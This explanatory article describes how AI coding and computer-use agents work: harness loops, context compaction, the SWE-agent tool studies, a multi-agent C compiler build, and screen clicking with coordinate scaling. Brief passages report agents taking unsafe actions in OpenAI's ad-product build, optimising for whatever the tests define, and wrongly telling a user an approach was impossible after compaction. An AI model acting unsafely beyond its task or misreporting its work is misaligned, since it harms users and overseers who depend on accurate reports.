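# AI agents that write code and operate computers

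## What are computer-use agents and coding agents?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software by viewing the screen and then clicking, scrolling and typing. A coding agent works mainly by reading and editing files and running commands. Both belong to the broader category of AI agents, which are models that use software tools in repeated steps to pursue a user's goal. Companies first released the two as separate products. As of late 2026, the same model in the same product usually does both, and a single task often requires both.

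Suppose an employee types, "File my expenses for the Leeds trip. The receipts are in my email." A chatbot without tools can explain how expense claims generally work. If the employee pastes in the receipts, it can add them up and draft a covering note, but the employee still has to file the claim. A fixed automation script can file it, provided somebody wrote the script for this mailbox and this expenses site. The script searches for messages with "receipt" in the subject line, saves the attachments, opens the form and copies each amount into its box, and it can do this a thousand times at almost no cost. But if the finance department moves a field or a taxi firm sends a photograph instead of a PDF, the script will stop or continue with wrong numbers, because nobody wrote a step to handle the change.

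An agent starts from the request. It searches the mailbox, opens the receipts, reads the total off the photograph, lists the amounts in a spreadsheet and begins to fill in the form. The form rejects a date, so the agent retypes it in another format. Before pressing "submit", it asks whether the minibar charge belongs in the claim. The model produces each step after receiving the result of the previous one. This lets the agent read the photograph that the script could not handle, but it also means that two runs of the same request can go differently. Companies present the technology with similar examples. GitHub (2026) demonstrated its assistant Copilot on an expense report in a web browser, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) gives submitting expenses as a typical task.

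### The model, the harness and the loop

An agent is built around a model, in practice a large language model that takes in text and images and produces text. The model cannot open a file or move a cursor itself, so it produces a tool call, a structured request for another program to do something such as click a point or run a command. That program, called the harness (some developers say "scaffold"), passes observations to the model, carries out the tool calls and enforces limits on them.

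Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did not supply a computer with the first public version of computer use, so the division of labour was easy to see. In *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, the programmer Willison (2024) describes running an isolated copy of the Linux operating system on his laptop and connecting it to the model through Anthropic's demonstration code. That code sent screenshots to the model and received commands back, and a small utility turned the commands into mouse movements.

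*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes in detail what passes between the model and the harness. Bolin, who works on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, follows a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the text file that introduces the project. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the sandbox (the isolated environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach), the name of the current folder and, last, the user's message. One of the tools is a shell, a program that runs typed commands. Its entry in the list specifies what a request must contain: the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. The model responds with a tool call to print the README. The harness runs the command, adds the file's text to the end of the prompt and sends everything back to the model,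 which can now base its next step on the file's contents. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a message to the user instead of another tool call. The message may be a report that the diagram is in place or a question.

Computer-use agents and coding agents both observe, reason, act and observe the result, repeating this until it is time to stop or ask the user. They differ in what they observe and which actions they take. In OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the model receives a screenshot, reasons in writing about the next step based on earlier screenshots and actions, and then clicks, scrolls or types. It continues until it judges the task complete or needs something from the user.

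This loop ends when the model stops producing tool calls, whether or not the expense claim went through. A developer who wants to check that the job is done has to add that step, for instance by giving the agent tests to run or having a person review the result.

The loop also has a cost that grows as it turns. Codex does not rely on the server to remember a conversation, so the harness resends the whole history with every call. If each step adds the same amount of text, the first call carries one portion, the second two, and so on, for a total of n(n+1)/2 portions after n steps. A hundred steps mean 5,050 portions sent, where the session itself produced a hundred. Caching rescues the arithmetic: the provider reuses its earlier computation for any opening stretch of the prompt that has not changed, and as Bolin explains, the model's work then grows in line with the length of the session and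 no longer with its square. To keep that saving, Codex avoids editing the earlier part of a prompt. When the user switches folders halfway through, the harness adds a new message at the end. The saving shows up in prices too. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's top public model, Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, lists $8 per million tokens of fresh input and $0.40 for cached input, a twentieth as much. (Tokens are the word fragments in which models process text.)

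Caching makes a long history cheaper but not shorter, and the model's context window sets a hard limit on its length. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call, including both input and output. Google's Gemini 4 Neon has a context window of a million tokens, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon for Faster Coding and Analysis* (Levytam, 2026). That is the length of several long novels, but an agent can make hundreds of tool calls on one request, and each may return a long file or another screenshot. Harnesses therefore use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary when the token count passes a threshold. Users of early Codex versions had to trigger compaction by hand, but the harness now does it automatically. The summary may omit details the agent needs later. In the expenses example, if it leaves out that two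 of the emails contained the same hotel bill, the agent may claim for it twice.

### Three ways to reach a program

An agent can use software through the same interfaces as people and other programs. A graphical interface has windows, menus and buttons. A command line takes typed instructions and returns text. An application programming interface, or API, is a set of requests that a program's makers publish so that other programs can use it without a screen. The expenses job might require all three. The agent could get every message from the dates of the trip with one API request to the mail service, add up the totals in three currencies with a few lines of code on the command line, and then click through a form on the company's old expenses site, which has no other interface.

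Products combine these routes differently. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, had a visual browser, a text-only browser, a command line and direct API access. OpenAI suggested using the API for a calendar, the text browser for large amounts of reading and the visual browser for sites designed for people. According to Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026), Claude first tries connectors, ready-made links to services such as Slack or Google Calendar, and takes over the browser, mouse and keyboard only where no connector exists. Anthropic acknowledges that working through the screen is slower.

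The argument for using the screen is that it lets an agent work with more software. GitHub points to older programs that have no API or command line, which an agent can operate only through the graphical interface. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers concentrate on visual observation and low-level control, because agents that work this way should carry over better to unfamiliar programs. This advice is compatible with Anthropic's order of preference, since a company that ships a product wants the most precise method available today, while researchers have reason to work on the method that covers the most software.

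### How the two kinds of agent developed

Language models used tools before they could use a screen. In December 2021 OpenAI described WebGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that answered questions by sending commands to a text-only browser. In October 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues published ReAct, a method in which a model alternates written reasoning with actions and reads the result of each action before continuing. Today's agents use the same basic loop. OpenAI's Code Interpreter later let ChatGPT write programs and run them on a machine that OpenAI hosted.

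These systems could not reliably identify where on a screen to click. Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet to do this and released computer use to developers as a public beta on 22 October 2024. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on full desktop operating systems, the model completed 14.9% of tasks from screenshots alone and 22.0% when allowed more steps, according to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024). The next-best system completed 7.8%. Anthropic called the feature experimental and warned that the model had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming. Willison tried it the same day. It searched his website for pelicans on the first attempt and compiled and ran a small C program, but failed to solve a Sudoku.

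OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with its Computer-Using Agent, the model behind a web assistant called Operator. It scored 38.1% on OSWorld, where people score 72.4%. OpenAI also published repeated trials of a few tasks, which give a better sense of the agent's abilities than the overall score. The agent added a shopping list to a to-do app in all ten attempts, but found a suitable townhouse on a property site in only three of ten. It found a London concert hall for a given day and budget in three of ten attempts, and in eight of ten when the prompt specified the hours and told it to check the site's filters. An agent that needs such detailed instructions still falls short of the expenses example.

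Coding agents came out in the same months. Anthropic released Claude Code as a limited preview on 24 February 2025. It ran in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* describes it as able to search and edit code, write and run tests, and send finished changes to GitHub, the site where many programmers store their work. OpenAI released its own terminal agent, Codex CLI, on 16 April. Willison (2025), in *openai/codex*, saw it as OpenAI's version of Claude Code, except that OpenAI published the source code under an open licence.

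These tools took most of a year to become dependable, at least for one heavy user. Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, recalls having to correct Claude Code so often that it did not clearly save time. That changed in November 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5, the first model whose results were right by default on everyday problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models did much the same for Codex that month. This is one programmer's memory, but he had been writing about these releases as they came out.

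By then the two kinds of agent had begun to overlap. ChatGPT agent had already combined Operator's ability to click with a command line on one virtual computer. Anthropic then found that developers were using Claude Code for almost everything else as well as coding, and on 12 January 2026 it released Cowork, which applies the same foundations to office work in a folder the user picks. One use suggested in Anthropic's *Cowork* is turning screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses. Willison (2026) writes in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent* that he had long considered Claude Code a general agent "disguised as a developer tool", since code and terminal commands can accomplish nearly anything on a computer.

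Coding agents also gained the ability to operate computers. In February 2026 Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had renamed Grok Build by December, began to give each of its cloud agents a virtual machine, or simulated computer. Cursor's *Cloud Agents with Computer Use* describes agents that open the software they have just changed, test it and return videos and screenshots as evidence. In *Cursor agents can now control their own computers*, Nelle and Robbins write that agents are limited if they cannot use what they build. One agent spent 45 minutes testing Cursor's documentation site, including the search box, menus and theme switch. Nelle and Robbins add that such agents, running on their own, produced more than 30% of the code changes that Cursor accepted into its product. Cursor reported this figure about its own use of its own tool, so it is a poor guide to what other firms should expect.

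The larger products also added computer use within the year. Claude Code and Cowork gained control of the user's mouse, keyboard and screen on 23 March. Codex gained it on 16 April, when OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) introduced agents with their own cursors. Several of these agents can work on one Mac while its owner does something else. GitHub Copilot added a public preview of computer use for Mac and Windows on 1 October.

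### The leading models in December 2026

The current leading models were released within ten days in November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, for the hardest projects, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, for everyday ones, on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists both coding and computer use among their improvements. Google released Gemini 4 Neon a day later. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, presents it as a lower-cost model for complex coding and analysis.

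Willison puts Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, the forerunner of GPT-6.2 Astra, in a class of models that can solve a problem by brute force once someone defines the goal and supplies the tools, and he thinks Gemini 4 Neon may belong there too. He tested the idea by giving Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper Anthropic model from September, and then Fable 5.2 access to five microphones in a room full of boxes and asking them to find the source of a mysterious beep. They located it to within about 40 centimetres. Ordinary office work can be harder for such models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the capabilities index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither they nor four other models met Epoch's standard for its employees on tasks from its own office.

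## How does an agent write, run and correct code?

Suppose the company in the expenses example wrote its own software, which has a bug. An employee uploads a hotel bill for £1,240.00, and it appears on the claim as £1.24. A developer types, "Big receipts come out a thousand times too small. Please fix it," and goes to lunch.

### One bug fix from start to finish

The agent first searches the repository (the folder holding a project's files and their history) for the code that reads amounts. It opens the file and, before changing anything, runs the code on the hotel bill to reproduce the fault. The log below is an invented example. Lines starting with a dollar sign are commands the agent asked the harness to run, the lines beneath them are the computer's output, and square brackets mark edits.

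```
$ grep -rn "def parse_amount" .
./expenses/amounts.py:6:def parse_amount(text):

$ tail -n 3 expenses/amounts.py
def parse_amount(text):
    number = re.search(r"\d+([.,]\d+)?", text).group()
    return Decimal(number.replace(",", "."))

$ python -c "from expenses.amounts import parse_amount; print(parse_amount('£1,240.00'))"
1.240

[edit amounts.py: delete every comma before reading the number]

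$ pytest -q
FAILED tests/test_amounts.py::test_german_receipt
  assert Decimal('1250') == Decimal('12.50')
1 failed, 46 passed

[edit amounts.py: delete a comma only if exactly three digits follow it]
[edit test_amounts.py: add the hotel bill as a new test]

$ pytest -q
48 passed
```

The function treats a comma as a decimal point, as German receipts do, so it reads 1,240 as 1.240. The agent's first repair fixes the hotel bill but turns a German lunch for €12.50 into €1,250. The developer had not mentioned German receipts, but a colleague happened to have written a test for them. The test's output shows the wrong amount beside the right one, and the agent uses this to revise its edit. It then submits the work, often as a pull request (a proposed change that others can review before it joins the main version of the program), and ends with a short report.

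The fix is still incomplete. A German bill for €1,240.00 would read "1.240,00 €", with the point and the comma swapped, and the repaired function turns that into €1.24. None of the 48 tests covers such a bill, so all of them pass.

Code suits this way of working better than most material. A program is text, which is what a language model reads and writes, and the agent can run it seconds after writing it. The feedback is precise. An error message usually gives the line where the program stopped, and a test either passes or fails. An agent that drafts a covering letter gets no comparable feedback until a person reads it. While the work stays in local files, the agent can also undo a mistaken edit and try again. Developers also use test results to train models.

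### ReAct, SWE-agent and the design of tools

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) led agents to alternate thought and action by treating a written thought as one more kind of action. If A is the set of actions that an environment accepts and L is the set of all possible pieces of language, a ReAct agent chooses from their union, A ∪ L. An action from A, such as a Wikipedia search, returns an observation. A thought from L changes nothing outside the model, but it joins the context from which the model produces its next step. The method required no training. Yao and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt of PaLM-540B, a Google model, which then continued in the same style.

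The early results were mixed. On questions that require several Wikipedia articles, ReAct got 27.4% right, against 25.7% for acting without thoughts and 29.4% for reasoning without actions. It beat both at checking factual claims. The methods differed most clearly in how they failed. In a sample of wrong answers that Yao and colleagues read, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning without actions and none of ReAct's. But ReAct sometimes repeated the same thoughts and actions and could not get out of the loop, a problem that users of coding agents will recognise.

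*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for ReAct's gains. Based on tests in a text-based game, it attributes them to how closely the worked examples resemble the task, and finds that even using synonyms in the examples could disrupt the method. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a theory of why models plan well, but less so to the loop itself, because an agent has to see a test's output before it can respond to it.

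Programmers use editors with many built-in aids, but researchers had been giving models a bare Linux shell. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) instead gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo a small set of commands for searching, viewing and editing files, and tested it on 300 real bug reports from the SWE-bench benchmark. The model fixed 18.0% of the bugs with these commands and 11.0% with the plain shell. Both versions had a worked example in the prompt. Removing it lowered the scores to 16.3% and 7.3%, so the example helped less than the commands did.

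Yang and colleagues also changed the tools one at a time:

| Version of SWE-agent | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Full version | 18.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Accepts edits that break the code's syntax | 15.0% |
| Keeps all earlier output in full, instead of the last five observations | 15.0% |
| Shows 30 lines of a file at a time, instead of 100 | 14.3% |
| Shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Shows search results one by one | 12.0% |
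| No editing command | 10.3% |

A difference of three percentage points is only nine bugs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The larger ones have plausible causes. When the agent got search results one at a time, it tended to page through every match until it ran out of money or context, and it did worse than with no search commands at all. Without an editing command, it had to rewrite whole files or use a clumsy search-and-replace utility, and neither showed it the result.

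The runs also followed much the same course as the expenses fix. The agent first reproduced the fault or looked for it in the code, and from about the fifth step it mostly alternated between editing and running code. In 51.7% of runs on the full benchmark, at least one edit failed the syntax check, and one failed edit made the next less likely to succeed. But about half of the failures on the 300 bugs happened because the agent's fix was wrong or too narrow, like the expenses fix that didn't handle large German bills.

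Stronger models depend less on special tools. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that GPT-6 Astra has since overtaken, in a harness that offers little more than a shell. The model fixed 84.4% of the 500 human-checked bugs in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4 Turbo was tested on a different set of bugs, so the scores are not directly comparable, but a bare shell is clearly no longer the handicap it was for GPT-4 Turbo.

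### How Codex and Claude Code arrange the work

Commercial harnesses nonetheless give the model more than a shell. Bolin explains that the model in Codex can also call a tool that writes and updates a plan, search the web, and use any other tools the user has connected. After each command, the harness returns the output along with the model's own earlier reasoning, which the harness stores in encrypted form. An agent that has worked out why the commas matter therefore does not have to do so again after running the tests.

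Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the work into gathering context, taking action and verifying the result, though these phases blend together. A question about the code may need only the first phase, while a large reorganisation may be mostly verification. The user can type a correction at any point, and the model reads it as soon as the current tool calls finish. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can undo the edit. These copies can't undo a change to a remote database, which is one reason sandboxes and approvals matter.

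### Keeping a long session going

The expenses fix would fit easily into one context window. Moving the whole program to a new database might not, and the harness would then have to compact the session. Claude Code's summary keeps the user's requests and the most important pieces of code, but Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may disappear. Codex receives a shorter list of items, including an encrypted one that, according to Bolin, preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. Users cannot read the encrypted item to see what is missing.

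Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, found a loss of this kind in an ordinary coding session. A user had complained that text copied from a terminal had stray line breaks and spaces. After a long investigation, the agent found a way to clean up the text as it was copied, and settled on it in its private reasoning. The context window filled up before the agent had written any of the code. After compaction, the agent declared the approach impossible, built a workaround and told the user that the original approach couldn't be done.

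Woolford and Suzuki froze the session just before the compaction and ran it forward repeatedly with Qwen3.8-27B, a small model that runs on a personal machine. The agent kept to its chosen approach in all 15 runs without compaction and in 13 of 35 with the harness's standard summary. It did so in 24 of 35 with the researchers' own method, which keeps everything the user and the agent wrote to each other and cuts the tool output. They repeated the comparison on an OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Terra, using a version of their method that could not retrieve the agent's old reasoning. The agent kept to its approach in 14 of 20 runs with that version and in none with the standard summary. All of Terra's summaries described the session as a finished investigation that had found no solution.

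The researchers picked this single case because compaction had gone wrong in it, so the figures do not show how often that happens. Compaction went wrong here because the decision existed only in the agent's reasoning, which the harness does not show to the model that writes the summary.

A long project may go through many compactions. According to *CliffCompaction* (2026), harnesses usually fold the old summary into the new one, so each summary loses more than the last. The paper's method instead keeps as much as possible of the text since the previous compaction word for word and discards everything earlier. The agent's later work preserves enough of the earlier knowledge that the method still worked in sessions of millions of tokens.

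Belcak and colleagues found that compaction did little harm. They forced Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to compact early and often on six benchmarks of long tasks, with limits of between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens. Compared with keeping the full history, accuracy changed by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points, and the estimated cost fell by at least half. They also had the models discard the conversation after every action and keep only a written description of the current state. Under this condition, GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 82.4% of the SWE-bench Verified bugs, two percentage points fewer than with its full history.

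These results probably differ because the tasks do. A benchmark task comes with a complete statement of what to do, which the harness in Belcak and colleagues' experiments repeated after each compaction. Many of the tasks are also short. With nothing removed, GPT-5.6 Sol's median SWE-bench Verified run peaked at 18,000 tokens. The copying problem was open-ended, and the agent needed to remember a choice it had made itself. Accuracy can also miss the effects of forgetting, because an agent that forgets its plan and finds another one still passes. Frequent compaction therefore looks safe for well-specified fixes but riskier where the agent and the user work out the goal as they go.

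Belcak and colleagues agree that compaction loses information. They note that an agent that has to recall every coin toss in a long series will eventually fail unless the harness keeps a full record that the agent can search. OpenAI introduced much the same idea in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a mode of Codex in which the model keeps notes from one context window to the next and earlier windows remain searchable, so the agent can look up a test result that it left out of its notes. A forum post, *Experimental Context Management / Compaction in Codex*, adds that the model can also open a fresh context window and continue from its notes. The mode was optional at first, and OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks.

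A searchable history helps only if the agent thinks to search it. One of the compaction methods that Woolford and Suzuki tested, pi-vcc, included a tool for searching earlier messages. With it, the agent kept the original approach in 12 of 35 runs, no better than with a plain summary. The tool could not search the agent's reasoning, where the decision was. Even if it could, an agent that believes it has already ruled something out has little reason to search.

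Developers put rules that must never get lost in a file. Codex reads one called AGENTS.md, and Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md or, if there isn't one, AGENTS.md. The expenses team might write there that amounts can arrive in British or German format and that the agent must run all the tests before submitting. The harness loads the file at the start of every session, so its contents do not depend on a summary. Both products can also save what they learn about a user's preferences and habits, but OpenAI's *Memories* advises teams to keep required guidance in AGENTS.md or the project's documentation and to treat memories as a helpful extra. Instruction files also take up room in the context window, and OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* tells developers to revisit theirs to avoid bloat.

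A harness can also keep material out of the main session by giving part of the job to a subagent, a second agent with its own context window. If the expenses agent needs to find every place where the program reads an amount, a subagent can open two hundred files and return a paragraph. The files never enter the main agent's context window, which saves space but leaves the agent relying on another summary. A subagent reports only to the agent that started it. Claude Code also has an experimental feature called agent teams, whose members Anthropic describes as separate sessions that share a task list and send each other messages.

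### What a large team of agents adds and costs

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes having 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can execute. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processor, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It can also compile a working version of the game Doom.

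The sessions cost just under $20,000 in total, or about $10 each. Carlini considers that a fraction of what it would have cost him to write the compiler himself. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, a ratio of roughly fourteen to one, which suggests how much of the work is rereading.

No agent was in charge. Each worked in its own isolated container on its own copy of the code, and claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system (the software that tracks changes to a project) made one of them choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with the other agents' work, and the harness started a new session with an empty context. The new session therefore had to learn the state of the project from progress files written in earlier sessions. Some agents had ongoing jobs, such as removing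 duplicate code or maintaining the documentation.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests, because unsupervised agents will solve whatever problem the tests define. To suit the agents reading the output, the tests printed only a few lines and sent the rest to a log file, much as SWE-agent's tools had kept their output short. The harness also had a fast option that ran a 1% or 10% sample of the tests, because the model can't track time and would spend hours running them.

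Sixteen agents were useful as long as there were many separate failing tests to fix. But compiling the Linux kernel was one enormous task, and all the agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. The harness compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. A failure then pointed to the selected files, so each agent could work on a different bug. Few projects have a finished, trusted version of what they are trying to build, or test suites as thorough as those for C compilers. The result is therefore better evidence of what agents can do under excellent checks than of what they would do with an ordinary company's software.

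Even with those checks, the compiler needed GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and its assembler and linker, the tools that finish the translation, were buggy. The programs it produced with every optimisation on were less efficient than those GCC produced with every optimisation off. Towards the end, new features kept breaking old ones, and Carlini could not get the model past that point. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) relays a review by Chris Lattner, the creator of the widely used compiler framework LLVM. Lattner was generally impressed, and concluded that design and stewardship matter more once agents automate the implementation.

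Companies have since built commercial products in a similar way. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports a talk in which Brian Yang of OpenAI explained how Codex agents built the company's advertising product for ChatGPT in six weeks, with no human-written code. Yang's team relied on sandboxes, several layers of tests, and people who reviewed the agents' pull requests in batches. Yang described problems including unsafe actions by agents and low-quality code, or "slop", and advised other companies to adopt the method gradually.

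## How does an agent operate a screen, and when is code the better route?

The company's old expenses site has no API, so the agent from the earlier example has to fill in the claim form the way an employee would. Suppose it has read the hotel bill for £1,240.00 and now needs to enter that amount in the right box.

### One step on the screen

The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's request and the history so far. The model finds the Amount box in the picture and returns a command to left-click at (640, 360), which is 640 pixels from the left edge and 360 from the top. The harness moves the cursor there, clicks, waits for the page to react, and sends back a new screenshot. The box now has a highlighted border, so the model returns a command to type 1240.00. The cycle continues until the form is complete.

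The model sees only these still pictures, so the wait before each screenshot matters. The sample code in Anthropic's *Computer use tool* pauses for half a second after a click. If the expenses site needs two seconds, the next screenshot will show the old page, and the model may conclude that its click missed and click again. A second click does no harm in a text box, but it could file the claim twice if it lands on the "Submit" button. The model can ask for a longer pause of up to five minutes when it expects a slow page.

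Anthropic's toolset has 17 actions:

| Purpose | Actions |
|---|---|
| Looking | take a screenshot, zoom in on a region, report the cursor's position |
| Pointing and clicking | left, right, middle, double and triple click; move the cursor without clicking |
| Dragging | drag from one point to another, press the mouse button, release it |
| Scrolling | turn the scroll wheel at a given point |
| Typing | type text, press a key or key combination, hold a key down |
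| Waiting | pause for a number of seconds |

OpenAI's equivalent has nine actions and no zoom. Zooming returns part of the screen at full resolution, so the model can read small text that is blurred in a shrunken screenshot. Dropdown menus and scrollbars can be awkward to operate with a mouse, so Anthropic suggests using keyboard shortcuts for them. It also warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action has worked without checking, and recommends prompting it to take a screenshot after every step and judge the result.

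Screenshots use up tokens. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, Claude processes an image in patches of 28 by 28 pixels, each counted as one token. On current models a 1920×1080 screenshot comes to 2,691 tokens, or about one cent at Claude Opus 5.5's input price. A hundred of them fill more than 25% of a one-million-token context window. The harness could delete old screenshots, but each deletion changes the earlier part of the prompt and loses the caching discount. Anthropic therefore suggests deleting them in bulk, removing all but the last three every 25 turns. For several of its newer models, including Opus 5.5, it advises against deleting screenshots in the harness at all, because removing one also invalidates the reasoning that the model produced after it.

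### Finding the right point

A model can correctly decide to press "Submit" and still click "Save draft" next to it. Finding the exact place of an intended control on the screen is called grounding, and ScreenSpot-Pro is a common test of it. The model is given a high-resolution screenshot of a professional program and a short description of a control, and it succeeds if it picks a point inside that control. In September 2026, OpenAI reported scores of 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, 76.9% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, all without tools.

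That is about two-thirds fewer misses from one OpenAI model to the next, and small differences per click add up over a task. If every click were as hard as these and the agent never corrected a miss, GPT-5.6 Sol would complete a ten-click task with probability 0.769¹⁰, or 7%, and GPT-6 Astra with probability 0.927¹⁰, or 47%. Real tasks are easier because most buttons are larger than the controls in professional software, and an agent that looks at the next screenshot can notice a miss and try again.

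Small targets are the main difficulty. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), which covers the Claude 4.6 and 4.7 models, reports that the models clicked ordinary buttons and input fields reliably, but not checkboxes, dropdown arrows and small toggle switches. A checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 4K display is only about 5 pixels wide after the harness shrinks the screenshot to 1280×720. Zooming in, enlarging the interface and using the keyboard each helped. Cutting the screenshot into tiles or drawing a coordinate grid over it did not consistently help.

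### Converting coordinates

The model's coordinates refer to the picture it received, which may be smaller than the real screen. The harness has to convert them before it clicks:

screen x = picture x × (screen width ÷ picture width)

The same rule applies to y, with heights in place of widths.

A 2560×1440 screen has about 3.69 million pixels. If a model accepts images of at most 1.15 million pixels, each side of the screenshot has to scale by √(1.15 ÷ 3.69), or about 0.5585, which gives an image of roughly 1430×804. If the model outputs a click at (700, 400) in that image, the harness divides both coordinates by 0.5585 and clicks at about (1253, 716) on the real screen.

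A harness that skips this step clicks at (700, 400) on the real screen, which is 553 pixels too far left and 316 too high. Every click lands 44% closer to the top-left corner than it should, so the error grows with distance from that corner. A menu there may still open, while a click meant for a "Submit" button near the bottom right misses by more than a thousand pixels. This can look like the model is misreading the screen, and a developer could easily waste a day on better prompts. Anthropic lists clicks that are consistently off in one direction as a sign of a scaling fault.

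The limit of 1.15 million pixels applied to the Claude 4.6 models. Claude 4.7 and later models accept images of up to 2,576 pixels on the longer side and 4,784 patches. A 2560×1440 screenshot is 92 patches wide and 52 high, exactly 4,784 patches, so it now fits without shrinking, and a click at (700, 400) needs no rescaling. A 4K screenshot still has to shrink to 2576×1449.

The figure of 1.15 million was also only a rule of thumb. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the exact rule for the older models; that rule counts patches and shrinks a screen of this shape to 1456×819. If a harness leaves the shrinking to Anthropic's servers but converts coordinates as if the image were 1430 pixels wide, the example click lands 22 pixels too far right, which is enough to miss a checkbox. With the current computer-use toolset, the servers reject an oversized screenshot instead of shrinking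 it, so the developer gets an error message rather than a misplaced click.

In long sessions, a stricter size limit can apply to every image once a request contains more than 20. Anthropic's guide to images gives this limit as 3,000 pixels a side, but its computer-use guide gives 2,000. A harness that follows the 2,000-pixel limit would have to shrink screenshots of the 2560×1440 screen after all.

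On Macs with Retina displays, screenshots often have twice as many pixels in each direction as the coordinate system used for clicks, so the harness has to halve the model's coordinates. Google's *Computer use* describes how Gemini models avoid part of this problem by giving positions relative to the size of the picture, which the harness then scales to the browser window. OpenAI's models accept much larger pictures, and OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* advises developers to keep the original resolution when coordinates have to be precise.

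### Screenshots, accessibility trees and page structure

An agent working in a browser can often avoid coordinates. Operating systems and browsers provide an accessibility tree, a structured list of an application's controls, so that screen readers can describe them to blind users. An agent can read the same list. For the expenses form, it might look like this:

```
textbox  "Amount"        [ref_7]
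combobox "Currency"      [ref_8]
checkbox "Paid by card"  [ref_9]
button   "Submit claim"  [ref_10]
```

To submit the form, the model outputs a command to click ref_10, and the harness looks up which control that is. It doesn't matter how small the button is or whether the page has shifted since the agent read the list.

A browser turns a page's code into an even more detailed tree of elements, the document object model (DOM). It includes hidden fields, link addresses and the values behind the labels, and a script can read or change any of them.

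| | Screenshot | Accessibility tree | DOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows | what a person would see, including layout, charts and images | names and types of controls, as text | every element of the page, including hidden ones |
| Misses | anything hidden, off-screen or too small to read | drawn graphics, video, remote desktops, some embedded frames | how the page looks, and anything drawn as a graphic |
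| Cost | about 2,700 tokens at 1920×1080 on current Claude models | often less than a screenshot, but more for a large page | very high in full, low if a script fetches one value |

Anthropic's *Browser use tool* recommends reading the tree first and using screenshots only for what it leaves out. The documentation for Playwright, a browser automation tool, says the tree takes far fewer tokens than screenshots or a full copy of the DOM, but this depends on the page. Anthropic lets one reading of the tree run to 50,000 characters, which is some 12,500 tokens at about four characters per token, or more than four screenshots. On a big page, an agent can save tokens by requesting only the interactive controls or only one part of the tree.

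The tree also depends on how well the site's developers labelled their controls. If the "Submit" button is a picture with no label, the tree may list a nameless button or nothing at all, while a screenshot shows the word. Screenshots can miss things too. Anthropic describes dropdown menus that the operating system draws outside the browser's picture of the page, so the agent opens the menu, sees no change and appears to be failing at a simple task. Keyboard navigation or a script gets around this.

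### Batches, and pop-ups that move

Taking a screenshot after every keystroke is slow, so current models can ask for several actions at once. For the expenses form, one response might contain this batch:

```
left_click   (640, 360)
type         1240.00
key          Tab
type         Hotel, Leeds
screenshot
```

When the model sends a batch of actions, the harness carries them out in order, and the model receives the result only at the end. Five actions therefore need one call to the model instead of five. Anthropic tells developers that if an action fails, the harness should skip the rest of the batch and report which actions did not run, because the model's plan for them depended on the earlier ones working.

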